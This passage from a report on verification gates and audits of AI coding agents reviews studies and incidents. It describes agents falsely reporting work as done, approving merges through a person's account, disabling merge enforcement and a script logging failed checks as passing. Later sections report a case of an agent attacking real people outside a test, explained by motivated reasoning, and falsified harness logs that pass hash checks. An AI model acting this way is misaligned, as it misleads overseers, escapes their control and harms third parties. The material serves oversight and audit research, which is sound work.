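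Koch allows no exception for four things: the identity of whoever acts, the integrity of the receipt, the link to the exact commit, and the integrity of the gate. Without them, nobody could trust even the record of an exception.

### What enforcement adds to review

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available comparison between using checks as a gate and treating the same checks' results as advice. Its system treats "tested", "reviewed" and "done" as claims by the agent, and changes a task's status only when fresh evidence about the current code satisfies the gate. Otherwise the agent has to repair the work or stop.

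The experiment had 9,240 runs, including 1,800 cases for each method in which the researchers had planted a problem. They counted how often an agent's work passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

| Method | Passed visible tests, failed hidden ones | Share of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 31 | 1.7% |
| Loop with a non-binding reviewer | 14 | 0.8% |
| Loop with a binding gate | 2 | 0.1% |

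The planned main comparison, between the simple loop and the gate, showed an improvement of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5). The middle row is more informative for a team that already has AI reviewers, because it suggests much of the benefit comes from making the review binding. According to the Proof-or-Stop project's page, the gated loop used almost the same number of tokens as the loop with a non-binding reviewer.

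The absolute differences are small because even the simple loop rarely went wrong in this way. The experiment also used only one model family, and with only 24 tasks, a few unusual ones could account for much of the result. A team with harder tasks might gain more or less.

In separate tests, the researchers tried 18 kinds of tampering with the system's receipts, and the system rejected them all. The receipts used a local key, so the tests provide little evidence about tampering by whoever holds that key.

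### When "done" implies that the goal holds

Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, sets out what a gate needs for a report of "done" to be trustworthy. A language model first turns the goal into a plan, in which each step has a condition and a program that checks it. A scheduler then starts a fresh agent session for each unit of work. Let $G$ be the goal and $g_s$ the condition for step $s$. The argument rests on three assumptions:

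- Sound checks: if the check for step $s$ passes, $g_s$ is true.
- Enforcement: the system can report "done" only if every check in the plan actually ran and passed.
- Coverage: if all the conditions are true, the goal holds.

The proof takes three short steps. Suppose the system reports "done". By enforcement, every check ran and passed. Because the checks are sound, every condition is true, and by coverage the goal holds:

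$$\text{done} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every check passed} \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_s g_s \;\Rightarrow\; G$$

The argument does not rely on the agent's confidence. A check that wrongly fails does not weaken the guarantee, because it can stop the work but cannot produce a false "done".

The proof assumes that a condition stays true after it is checked. An agent could pass the test for step 1 and then break the tested behaviour in step 3. For the payment service, the simplest fix is to rerun every check on the final commit.

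Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with Reflexion, in which an agent reflects on its failures and tries again, and StateFlow, which follows a structured plan but can finish without passing a check. Three models attempted 70 tasks five times with each system. Twenty tasks were small programming problems with hidden traps, and 50 were repairs of real faults in open-source projects, taken from SWE-bench Lite.

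| Result | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported done, and correct | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Reported done, but wrong | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Correct, but not reported done | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Neither correct nor reported done | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Wrong results as a share of all 1,050 runs | 0.95% | 8.10% | 25.05% |
| Wrong results as a share of "done" reports | 11% | 48% | 47% |

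The paper gives 85 correct completions for Goal-Autopilot, but its four counts then add up to 1,055, and its percentages imply 80.

The last row matters most to anyone acting on a report of "done". By that measure the gate still helps a great deal, but less than the fall from 25.05% to 0.95% suggests, because Goal-Autopilot completed so little. On the real repairs, it solved nothing within the ten-minute limit, and all five of its "done" reports there were wrong.

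Most of the stalls also happened before any work began. In 866 of the 928 stalled runs, a separate audit rejected the plan after comparing it with the wording of the goal. Much of the difference from StateFlow may therefore come from refusing to start, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of requiring checks to pass, contrary to the paper's claim.

Deng attributes the ten remaining false completions to failures of coverage. The system's code enforces the checks, but a language model writes the plan, and the plan can omit part of the goal. In earlier trials, for example, one goal required a program to reject several kinds of dangerous file path, including absolute paths and links to other locations. The plan reduced these to a single check for an error, and the agent satisfied it with one line of code. The payment change could fail in the same way if the plan left out simultaneous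 retries.

On seven small Python tasks, two strong models made no false claims of completion with or without the gate, because they wrote correct code. In the first four tasks, the gate's only visible effect was that two correct programs were still waiting for their final check when time ran out.

Capable models still need gates. In the larger experiment, all ten false completions under Goal-Autopilot came from the strongest of the three models. Under StateFlow, that model falsely reported completion in 65% of its runs, compared with 4% and 7% for the others. The weaker models seldom produced anything plausible enough to report. The need for a gate depends on how difficult the task is for the model, which a shop can estimate only from its own work.

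### Stalled work and false blocks

A gate that rejects everything never lets a fault through, but it also blocks all legitimate work. Engineers therefore distinguish safety (here, the system never accepts an unsupported step) from liveness (legitimate work eventually gets through).

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) measures how much liveness can decline. Its system lets only one program change a task's official status, and only if the identities of the task, code, report and reviewer all match. The paper tests the system on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with 30 minutes for each, and compares it with simpler arrangements.

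| Arrangement | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| One ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Coding agent with an independent reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of the 19 LoopSkill runs reached final acceptance, though seven had produced a correct repair. Eight failed because a report or hash was not in the required form, and six because of identity or setup errors at the start. Three had not yet resolved a lost message, and two broke a rule early. Many failures were clerical. The language model had to copy long identifiers, choose among several hashes and fill in strict forms, and one mistake could block the work. The proposed remedy is to have ordinary software calculate the hashes and fill in the forms, leaving the model to work on the code.

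The results are exploratory. The researchers cut the study from 140 runs to 60 after seeing interim results, and the difference between LoopSkill and the arrangement with a reviewer comes from only four tasks (p = 0.125). They also did not measure how many bad changes LoopSkill would have accepted, so the safety gained in exchange for the lost work is unknown.

Requiring evidence before an agent finishes doesn't have to make it stall. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026), an agent may finish only if each part of its answer cites a recorded tool result from which a program can recalculate the same value. Among 66 runs that started with incomplete work, an agent with this gate never stopped too early, while one with a more permissive controller did so 40 times. The gated agent also completed slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 against 92. It needed on average 0.9 extra turns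 and 4,653 extra tokens, which cost about a quarter of a cent.

A likely reason for the difference from LoopSkill is that each rejection came with codes identifying the problem, such as a wrong date range, and the agent could often fetch what was missing. The tasks were also much easier to check than software because they were synthetic questions about data, with a known list of required answers. Few properties of a payment service can be recalculated as easily.

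False blocks are a bigger problem when most changes are sound. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and a gate catches 80% of these but wrongly blocks 5% of the sound changes. It stops 16 faulty changes and 49 sound ones, so about three quarters of its blocks are mistakes. If each false block takes an hour to resolve and each missed payment fault leads to 20 hours of work, the gate saves 320 hours and adds 49. For wording in emails, where a missed fault might lead to half an hour of work, the same gate would save 8 hours and still add 49.

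*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) reports a far worse ratio. An experimental checker flagged 518 cases to block and was right about only two. The data were mostly synthetic, and the checker could not block anything, so its mistakes did no harm. Trying a new check in this advisory mode first is an easy precaution. The shop could log for a month what the check would have blocked, and make it binding only if enough of those blocks were justified.

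### Delay and reviewers' time

In MewDesign's deployment, separate agents plan a change, write it, review it, release it to a test environment and reconcile the records afterwards. They communicate through GitHub records instead of private conversations. A person's approval is valid for one action on one version, and the system marks it as used.

The company's July audit covered five pull requests that had reached the approval stage for a test release. Three went on to the test environment, where the running service provided more evidence, and two stopped before merging.

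In the best-documented case, 8 hours and 59 minutes passed between the plan and the evidence from the test environment. The agent published its plan at 05:17. The system rejected a reply at 05:59 because it contained extra text besides the approval phrase, and a valid approval followed at 08:03. After the system locked the version, approval for the test release took another 70 minutes. Waiting for valid approvals took nearly four of the nine hours. About two of those came after the rejected reply, and a confirmation button would probably have avoided them.

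The strictness was useful later the same day. Review led to a new commit, which voided the approval and test evidence for the old one. The reviewing agent then found that the passing checks belonged to an earlier state and stopped instead of reusing them. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only one episode, at their own company. They did not measure how much working time people spent. People still decide on every merge and release to production.

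Reviewers may also ask for more evidence than the gate requires. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners. Of these, 61.1% said they require more evidence for changes written by AI than for those written by people. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. More than half counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change. This reasoning is slow, and test results can't replace it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence, before starting a review, that a known person would maintain the code. These answers are self-reported, and reviewers with many pull requests waiting may do less than they say.

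Many changes appear to avoid the queue altogether. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that changed both a program and the files that control its deployment. Between 43.1% and 56.2% merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes, while reviewed ones waited roughly 16 to 50 hours. Reviewers may have picked the harder changes, so review may not have caused the whole delay. But a two-day wait gives people a strong reason to bypass a gate, and a team should expect them to try.

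### Gates as targets and formalities

The most serious objection to gates is that they change what people and agents aim for. An agent that must pass a gate will look for whatever passes it, as with the lookup table passed off as a C compiler. People can turn a gate into a formality by approving whatever they are asked to review.

Testing the gate with work it should reject partly solves the first problem. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) did this with a catalogue of automated agent tasks and found 47 defective gates in code that had already passed review. Some checks passed when the thing they were supposed to check was missing, so an agent could succeed by deleting its work. The payment service could easily have such a check, since a test that looks only for duplicates also passes if every payment failed.

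After repairing the gates, the researchers tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the gates accepted none. They then froze the gates and introduced new kinds of damage, and the gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of the damaged work. The earlier perfect score had measured how well the repairs fitted the known defects, so a team that plants faults to test its gate should keep inventing new kinds of faults.

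Bhardwaj and colleagues also show how to add an AI reviewer without making a gate easier to fool. If a change must pass both the ordinary checks and the AI review, the reviewer may wrongly block more changes, but it cannot let through a change that the ordinary checks would have stopped, even if an agent persuades the reviewer to approve it.

The danger that checks become a formality is harder to deal with. Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, describes an example from his own work. Between 3 and 16 October, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding automatic dependency updates, had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's GitHub account. Sometimes the agent was passing on his decision, and sometimes he had left the decision to it. Neither he nor GitHub recorded which approvals were his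 own decisions.

Agents had also weakened the gate. In the days before this period, some had switched off enforcement around individual merges. One merge script recorded failed checks as passing.

Manji wrote a program to check the gate independently of GitHub's enforcement. For each merge, it checks whether someone other than the author approved the exact final commit before the merge, and whether the latest run of the required test on that commit had finished and passed. Between 28 September and 16 October, it found 24 merges without this evidence, some of them into branches that the rule did not cover. The program takes few resources to run, but it would accept all 71 agent-approved merges because they satisfied the rule as written.

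Those 71 need different remedies. An agent should have its own account, which cannot change the gate's settings or approve in a person's name. The head of payments could confirm critical merges with a physical key that no agent can use. That would show that she made the decision, but not that she thought about it, and a person who confirms thirty merges a day will soon stop reading them. She is more likely to think about each merge if she is asked only about payment changes and sees the open doubts and waivers first. Both of Bashi AI's engineers said that review mattered when the reviewer checked a change against something outside the changed lines. For a payment change, that could be the support team's list of recent refunds.

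## Auditing an agent's work afterwards

In mid-October, Bashi AI could have shown that every recent merge into its main code had an approval, but not that a person had decided on each one. An auditor months later will find many claims like these, and a small difference in wording can determine whether any record could confirm them.

Suppose the online shop tells its bank that a person approved every change the agent merged in March. In October, after a series of refunds, the bank sends an auditor to check.

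### Fixing the claim before looking

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The shop's sentence gives a period but no policy, records or rule, so the shop and the auditor first rewrite it.

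| Element | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Policy | Merge rules, version 4: before each merge, a person must approve the exact commit. One approval may cover several commits if it lists them all. |
| Scope | Every change that the agent's account merged into the payment service's shared code from 1 to 31 March |
| Agent's log | The software that runs the agent writes it |
| Approval record | The code-hosting site writes it, and the shop's IT team stores a daily copy |
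| Deployment record | The release platform, which the operations team runs, lists every merge in each release and the account that made it |

The rule for deciding allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one merge in scope broke the policy. If the breach is a missing approval, the approval record must be complete for the time when someone could have given it.
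- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records cover every merge in scope, and each merge followed the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original sentence. It excludes changes that the agent wrote but a developer merged, and changes to the shop's other services. The bank might have assumed that the original covered both, so the auditor should report the claim's exact wording along with the verdict.

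As with an evidence contract, the rule has to be set in advance. Otherwise, the auditor might later decide that approval of a nearly identical commit was good enough.

Zhao adapts this method from professional auditing. The international standard ISAE 3000 requires auditors to check, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The adaptation leaves out sampling, auditor independence, and materiality (how large an error must be to matter). Sampling is the least serious omission here, because a program can compare the hashes of all 930 merges that thirty a day would produce in March.

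### A constructed audit of the March merges

The shop might first offer its merge settings, which require an approval. These settings show what the code-hosting site should have enforced, but not what happened in March. Bashi AI found that agents can switch off enforcement around a merge, so an auditor can't decide whether the claim is true from the settings alone.

The auditor then compares the three records. The entries below are invented, and their hashes are shortened. The shop merges commits without changing them, so each commit keeps its hash.

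| Change | Agent's log | Approval record | Deployment record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41, on 4 March | Merged 6e02 at 10:14 | A developer's account approved 6e02 at 10:09 | 6e02 released | Follows the policy |
| 57, on 11 March | Merged b913 at 15:32, marked "approved" | A developer's account approved 2d7f at 15:20, and nobody approved b913 | b913 released | Breaks the policy |
| 63, on 19 March | Merged 70ca at 09:48, with no approval mentioned | The copy for that day is lost | 70ca released | Undecidable |

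For change 57, the developer approved one version, but the agent then pushed another, commit b913, at 15:26 and merged it six minutes later. The agent called the change "approved", which was true of the change in general but not of the commit that customers received. Nobody could have approved b913 before it existed, so the approval record needs to be complete only for those six minutes to show that b913 was merged without approval. If it is, this merge contradicts the March claim, regardless of how many others followed the rules.

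That verdict is about the policy. The new commit may have only corrected a comment. The records do not show that the agent was trying to avoid review, or whether b913 caused any of the refunds.

The auditor should not count the missing approval for change 63 as a second breach, because a developer may well have given it even though it is absent from the surviving records. Zhao would report the lost copy as a separate record-keeping failure. Even without change 57, this gap would have left the claim unsupported.

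Even change 41 depends on Zhao's assumption that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. Agents can approve through a person's account, as they did at Bashi AI. To support the words "a person", the shop also needs evidence that its agents could not use the developer's account.

A claim about "every" merge rightly gets the same verdict whether 1 or 500 of the 930 merges are exceptions. But the bank also needs to know how many merges followed the policy, how many broke it and how many could not be decided. The shop could then replace its claim with one that the records support.

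Zhao illustrates the method with a similar invented case about an agent that sends emails. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors reach better verdicts with the method. The proposed test would plant known violations, delete some of the records, count correct and incorrect verdicts, and measure how long each check takes.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Suppose the deployment record also lists commit e5d8, which the agent's account merged on 24 March. The agent's log has no entry for this merge, although every signature and link in the log passes verification. The logging software may have dropped the entry, the agent may have merged by a route that its software doesn't log, or a developer may have used the agent's account.

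If only the agent can use that account and the approval record is complete, e5d8 is another breach. If developers share the account, the auditor cannot tell whether the merge is in scope, so the finding is undecidable until another record, such as the code-hosting site's list of logins, shows who made the merge.

Without the deployment record, the auditor would not have known that there was a question. Signatures and hash chains protect integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries. Completeness means that every event that should be in the log is there, and a log cannot establish this about itself. Zhao proves it by comparing two possible histories:

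1. In one history, the agent makes merges a and b in March. Both have valid approvals, and its software logs both.
2. In the other, the agent also makes merge c without approval, and its software never logs it.
3. The signed log, $L$, is the same in both histories.
4. A rule $V$ that reads only the log must therefore give the same verdict, $V(L)$, in both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with c, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the history without it.

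A rule that never gives a wrong verdict can therefore only return "undecidable". Stronger cryptography does not help, because the signatures, the chain and any hash a witness keeps are all computed from the entries the software submitted. The statement the gateway sends to an outside party can reveal that someone later removed a receipt, but not that the gateway never wrote one.

The deployment record lists two merges in one history and three in the other, so it can tell them apart. The auditor should check the record and the agent's log against each other. A merge that appears only in the deployment record suggests that the log is incomplete, while one that appears only in the log may never have happened or may not have reached a release.

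This works only if every merge reaches the release platform and the platform records it accurately. An agent that could deploy code some other way would avoid both records. Similarly, receipts signed by the receiving service could not show that an agent skipped a required test because, as Figuera acknowledges, a call that the agent never makes leaves no receipt.

An audit can also miss existing records because nobody searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, it discovered that an AI-assisted search had left out a set of transcripts in which models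 also had internet access. This set contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The wider search is much stronger evidence, but it still depends on the first scan recognising signs of access. The shop would make the corresponding mistake if it checked every approval in a list of March merges without checking where the list came from.

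### An experiment with false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's harness, the software that runs it, keeps a false record. They gave a coding harness called aider a hash chain over its own log, then changed aider to falsify that log. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

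A separate program that the harness could not control recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, every process started, and every file changed. Comparing this log with the harness's own record exposed all 28 faults.

Neither result is surprising, because a hash chain confirms whatever the harness writes and the planted faults were the kind that a comparison detects. Later tests are more informative because the checks had to work on unfamiliar records, some of which were accurate.

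| Test | Altered records found | False alarms on unaltered records |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a DeepSeek model, in five log formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exceptions named beforehand, or 1 after the researchers added more |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, in three log formats, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exceptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes itself. The fall from 37 false alarms to one is weak evidence because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading those records. The GPT-5.5 result does not have this problem.

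The comparison also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records looked complete but lacked tool calls in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

Reading an agent's record carefully is a poor substitute for having an outside log. An AI reader based on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. One based on Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of altered records and 42% of unaltered ones. Twenty people also read the records, with three assigned to each, and their majority decisions flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones. In 74% to 91% of runs, the AI readers identified the fault the agent had been working on, so a record can help a reader understand a task even when the reader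 cannot tell whether the record is accurate.

In one variation, Dai and colleagues changed a failing test's output to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record. The outside log of model traffic therefore contained the same false result. But the process log had captured the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that contained a failure. The shop's build server should therefore record exit codes directly from the test program.

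The outside log records a run's final tool output only as an exit code, because that output never goes back to the model. An attacker who knew the rules got 35 false entries past the original check by repeating genuine sentences. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from another harness.

Whoever runs the outside log could also falsify it. Dai and colleagues checked their own log against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched exactly. An engineering team could ask its provider for such copies, if the provider still has them.

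Few teams have an outside log. The study examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. An AI model judged the frameworks from their source code. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the other partial credit. No person checked this particular finding, so we can reasonably treat it as a strong indication rather than a settled count.

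### What the records of a real incident settled

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity test in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the real internet and switched off the providers' safeguards against misuse. Some agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations, including the maintainer of an unrelated open-source project.

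AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, settled most of the factual questions within days.

| Question | What answered it |
|---|---|
| Was something wrong? | Network monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July |
| How many runs were affected? | A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them |
| Which models were responsible? | The same review attributed 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
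| Did the actions reach real services? | GitHub confirmed that some had violated its terms |
| Did the agent know that the people were real? | The first analysis gave a mixed picture |

Two of these answers came from records that the agents did not write. The alert mattered most, since AISI had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among Mythos 5's 43, which agrees with AISI's figures. Both organisations worked from the same transcripts, so this agreement adds little independent support.

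The last question was harder because Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated "personas". The transcript records that description, but it cannot show whether the model would have stopped if it had better information.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the situation:

1. They took the transcript up to a key action and summarised it with the same process as in the original test. Agents on long tasks routinely continue from such summaries.
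2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so nothing it did reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it continued in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications, which suggests that it did not act only because it lacked this information. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

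The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such a file. Every invalid reason the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task, and they describe this as evidence of "motivated reasoning".

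The replay makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, but it cannot show what happened inside the model in July. The researchers relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify, and models sometimes suspect that a replay is a simulation. The researchers also did not know how Anthropic had trained the model, so their suggestion that training favoured finishing tasks over sound reasoning remains a hypothesis.

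An auditor should therefore judge an agent's actions against the policy before reading its explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor probably would not have raised an alarm because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In the March audit, the agent's word "approved" could have reassured an auditor in the same way.

The shop would also find a replay difficult, because it would need the same model, instructions, tools and summary, and the provider might have withdrawn the model by October. AISI also had the models' full written reasoning, which customers usually don't get. But the shop doesn't need to know why the agent merged b913 to determine whether a person approved it.

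### Whether the law requires these records

The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. It distinguishes providers from deployers. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers use a system in their work. Four articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, are relevant here.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
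|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Providers | People must be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limitations, staying aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and stopping it |
| 19 | Providers | They must keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
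| 26 | Deployers | They must assign oversight to competent people, and keep the logs under their control for the same minimum period |

An amendment of 8 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. As Zhao reports, the duties in Articles 12 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Articles 19 and 26 concern the logs and oversight of the same systems.

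Using a coding agent on a payment service very probably does not make the agent high-risk. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices. Neither includes ordinary software development. The shop would therefore have no duty under these articles to keep its agent's logs, even after the new dates.

A different use could change the answer. If the shop asked the agent to build an AI system that decides which customers may pay later, that system could count as credit scoring, and the duties would then apply to it, not to the agent that wrote its code. If the shop used AI to rate its developers' performance from agents' session logs, that use could fall under the rules on employment.

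Even for a high-risk system, a company could have followed the articles and still lacked the evidence needed for the March audit. The six-month minimum retention period would have allowed it to delete a log from 19 March on 19 September, before the auditor arrived. Zhao also points out that Article 12 requires a system to record events but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Article 14 expects overseers to be able to understand the system's limitations, but an approval log would not show that the approver understood them.

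### What draft standards would add

Standards bodies are working on more detailed guidance, but the documents Zhao reviewed in September were still drafts. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a draft, AI 300-1, on public documentation for AI datasets and models. It leaves documentation of whole systems to future work, so its templates have no field for a control such as the shop's merge gate. The shop could fill in the templates completely without recording which merge rules were in force.

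Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. That would matter if the shop told its bank that an AI reviewer "catches 90% of faults". The auditor would need to know which version of the reviewer the shop had tested, on which faults, and how a trivial rule, such as flagging every change, would have scored.

The IETF's closest draft, known as AIMS, covers how agents prove their identity and obtain permission to act. An IETF working group has adopted it, which gives it more standing than the individual drafts on receipts, but it is unfinished and creates no legal duty. It assumes that a separate authorisation server issues each permission. Confirmations in the agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". If a developer typed "yes, merge it" in a chat with the agent, an auditor would therefore still look for a permission from the server.

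AIMS requires audit records that reveal tampering, and it lists seven minimum fields. These include the action that the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email or the hash of a merged commit. A log with only these fields could show that a developer approved a merge at 15:20 and that the agent merged at 15:32, so change 57 would have looked properly approved. In its 2026 list of risks for AI agents, OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends logging such details. The shop can add the hash to its own records without waiting for a standard.
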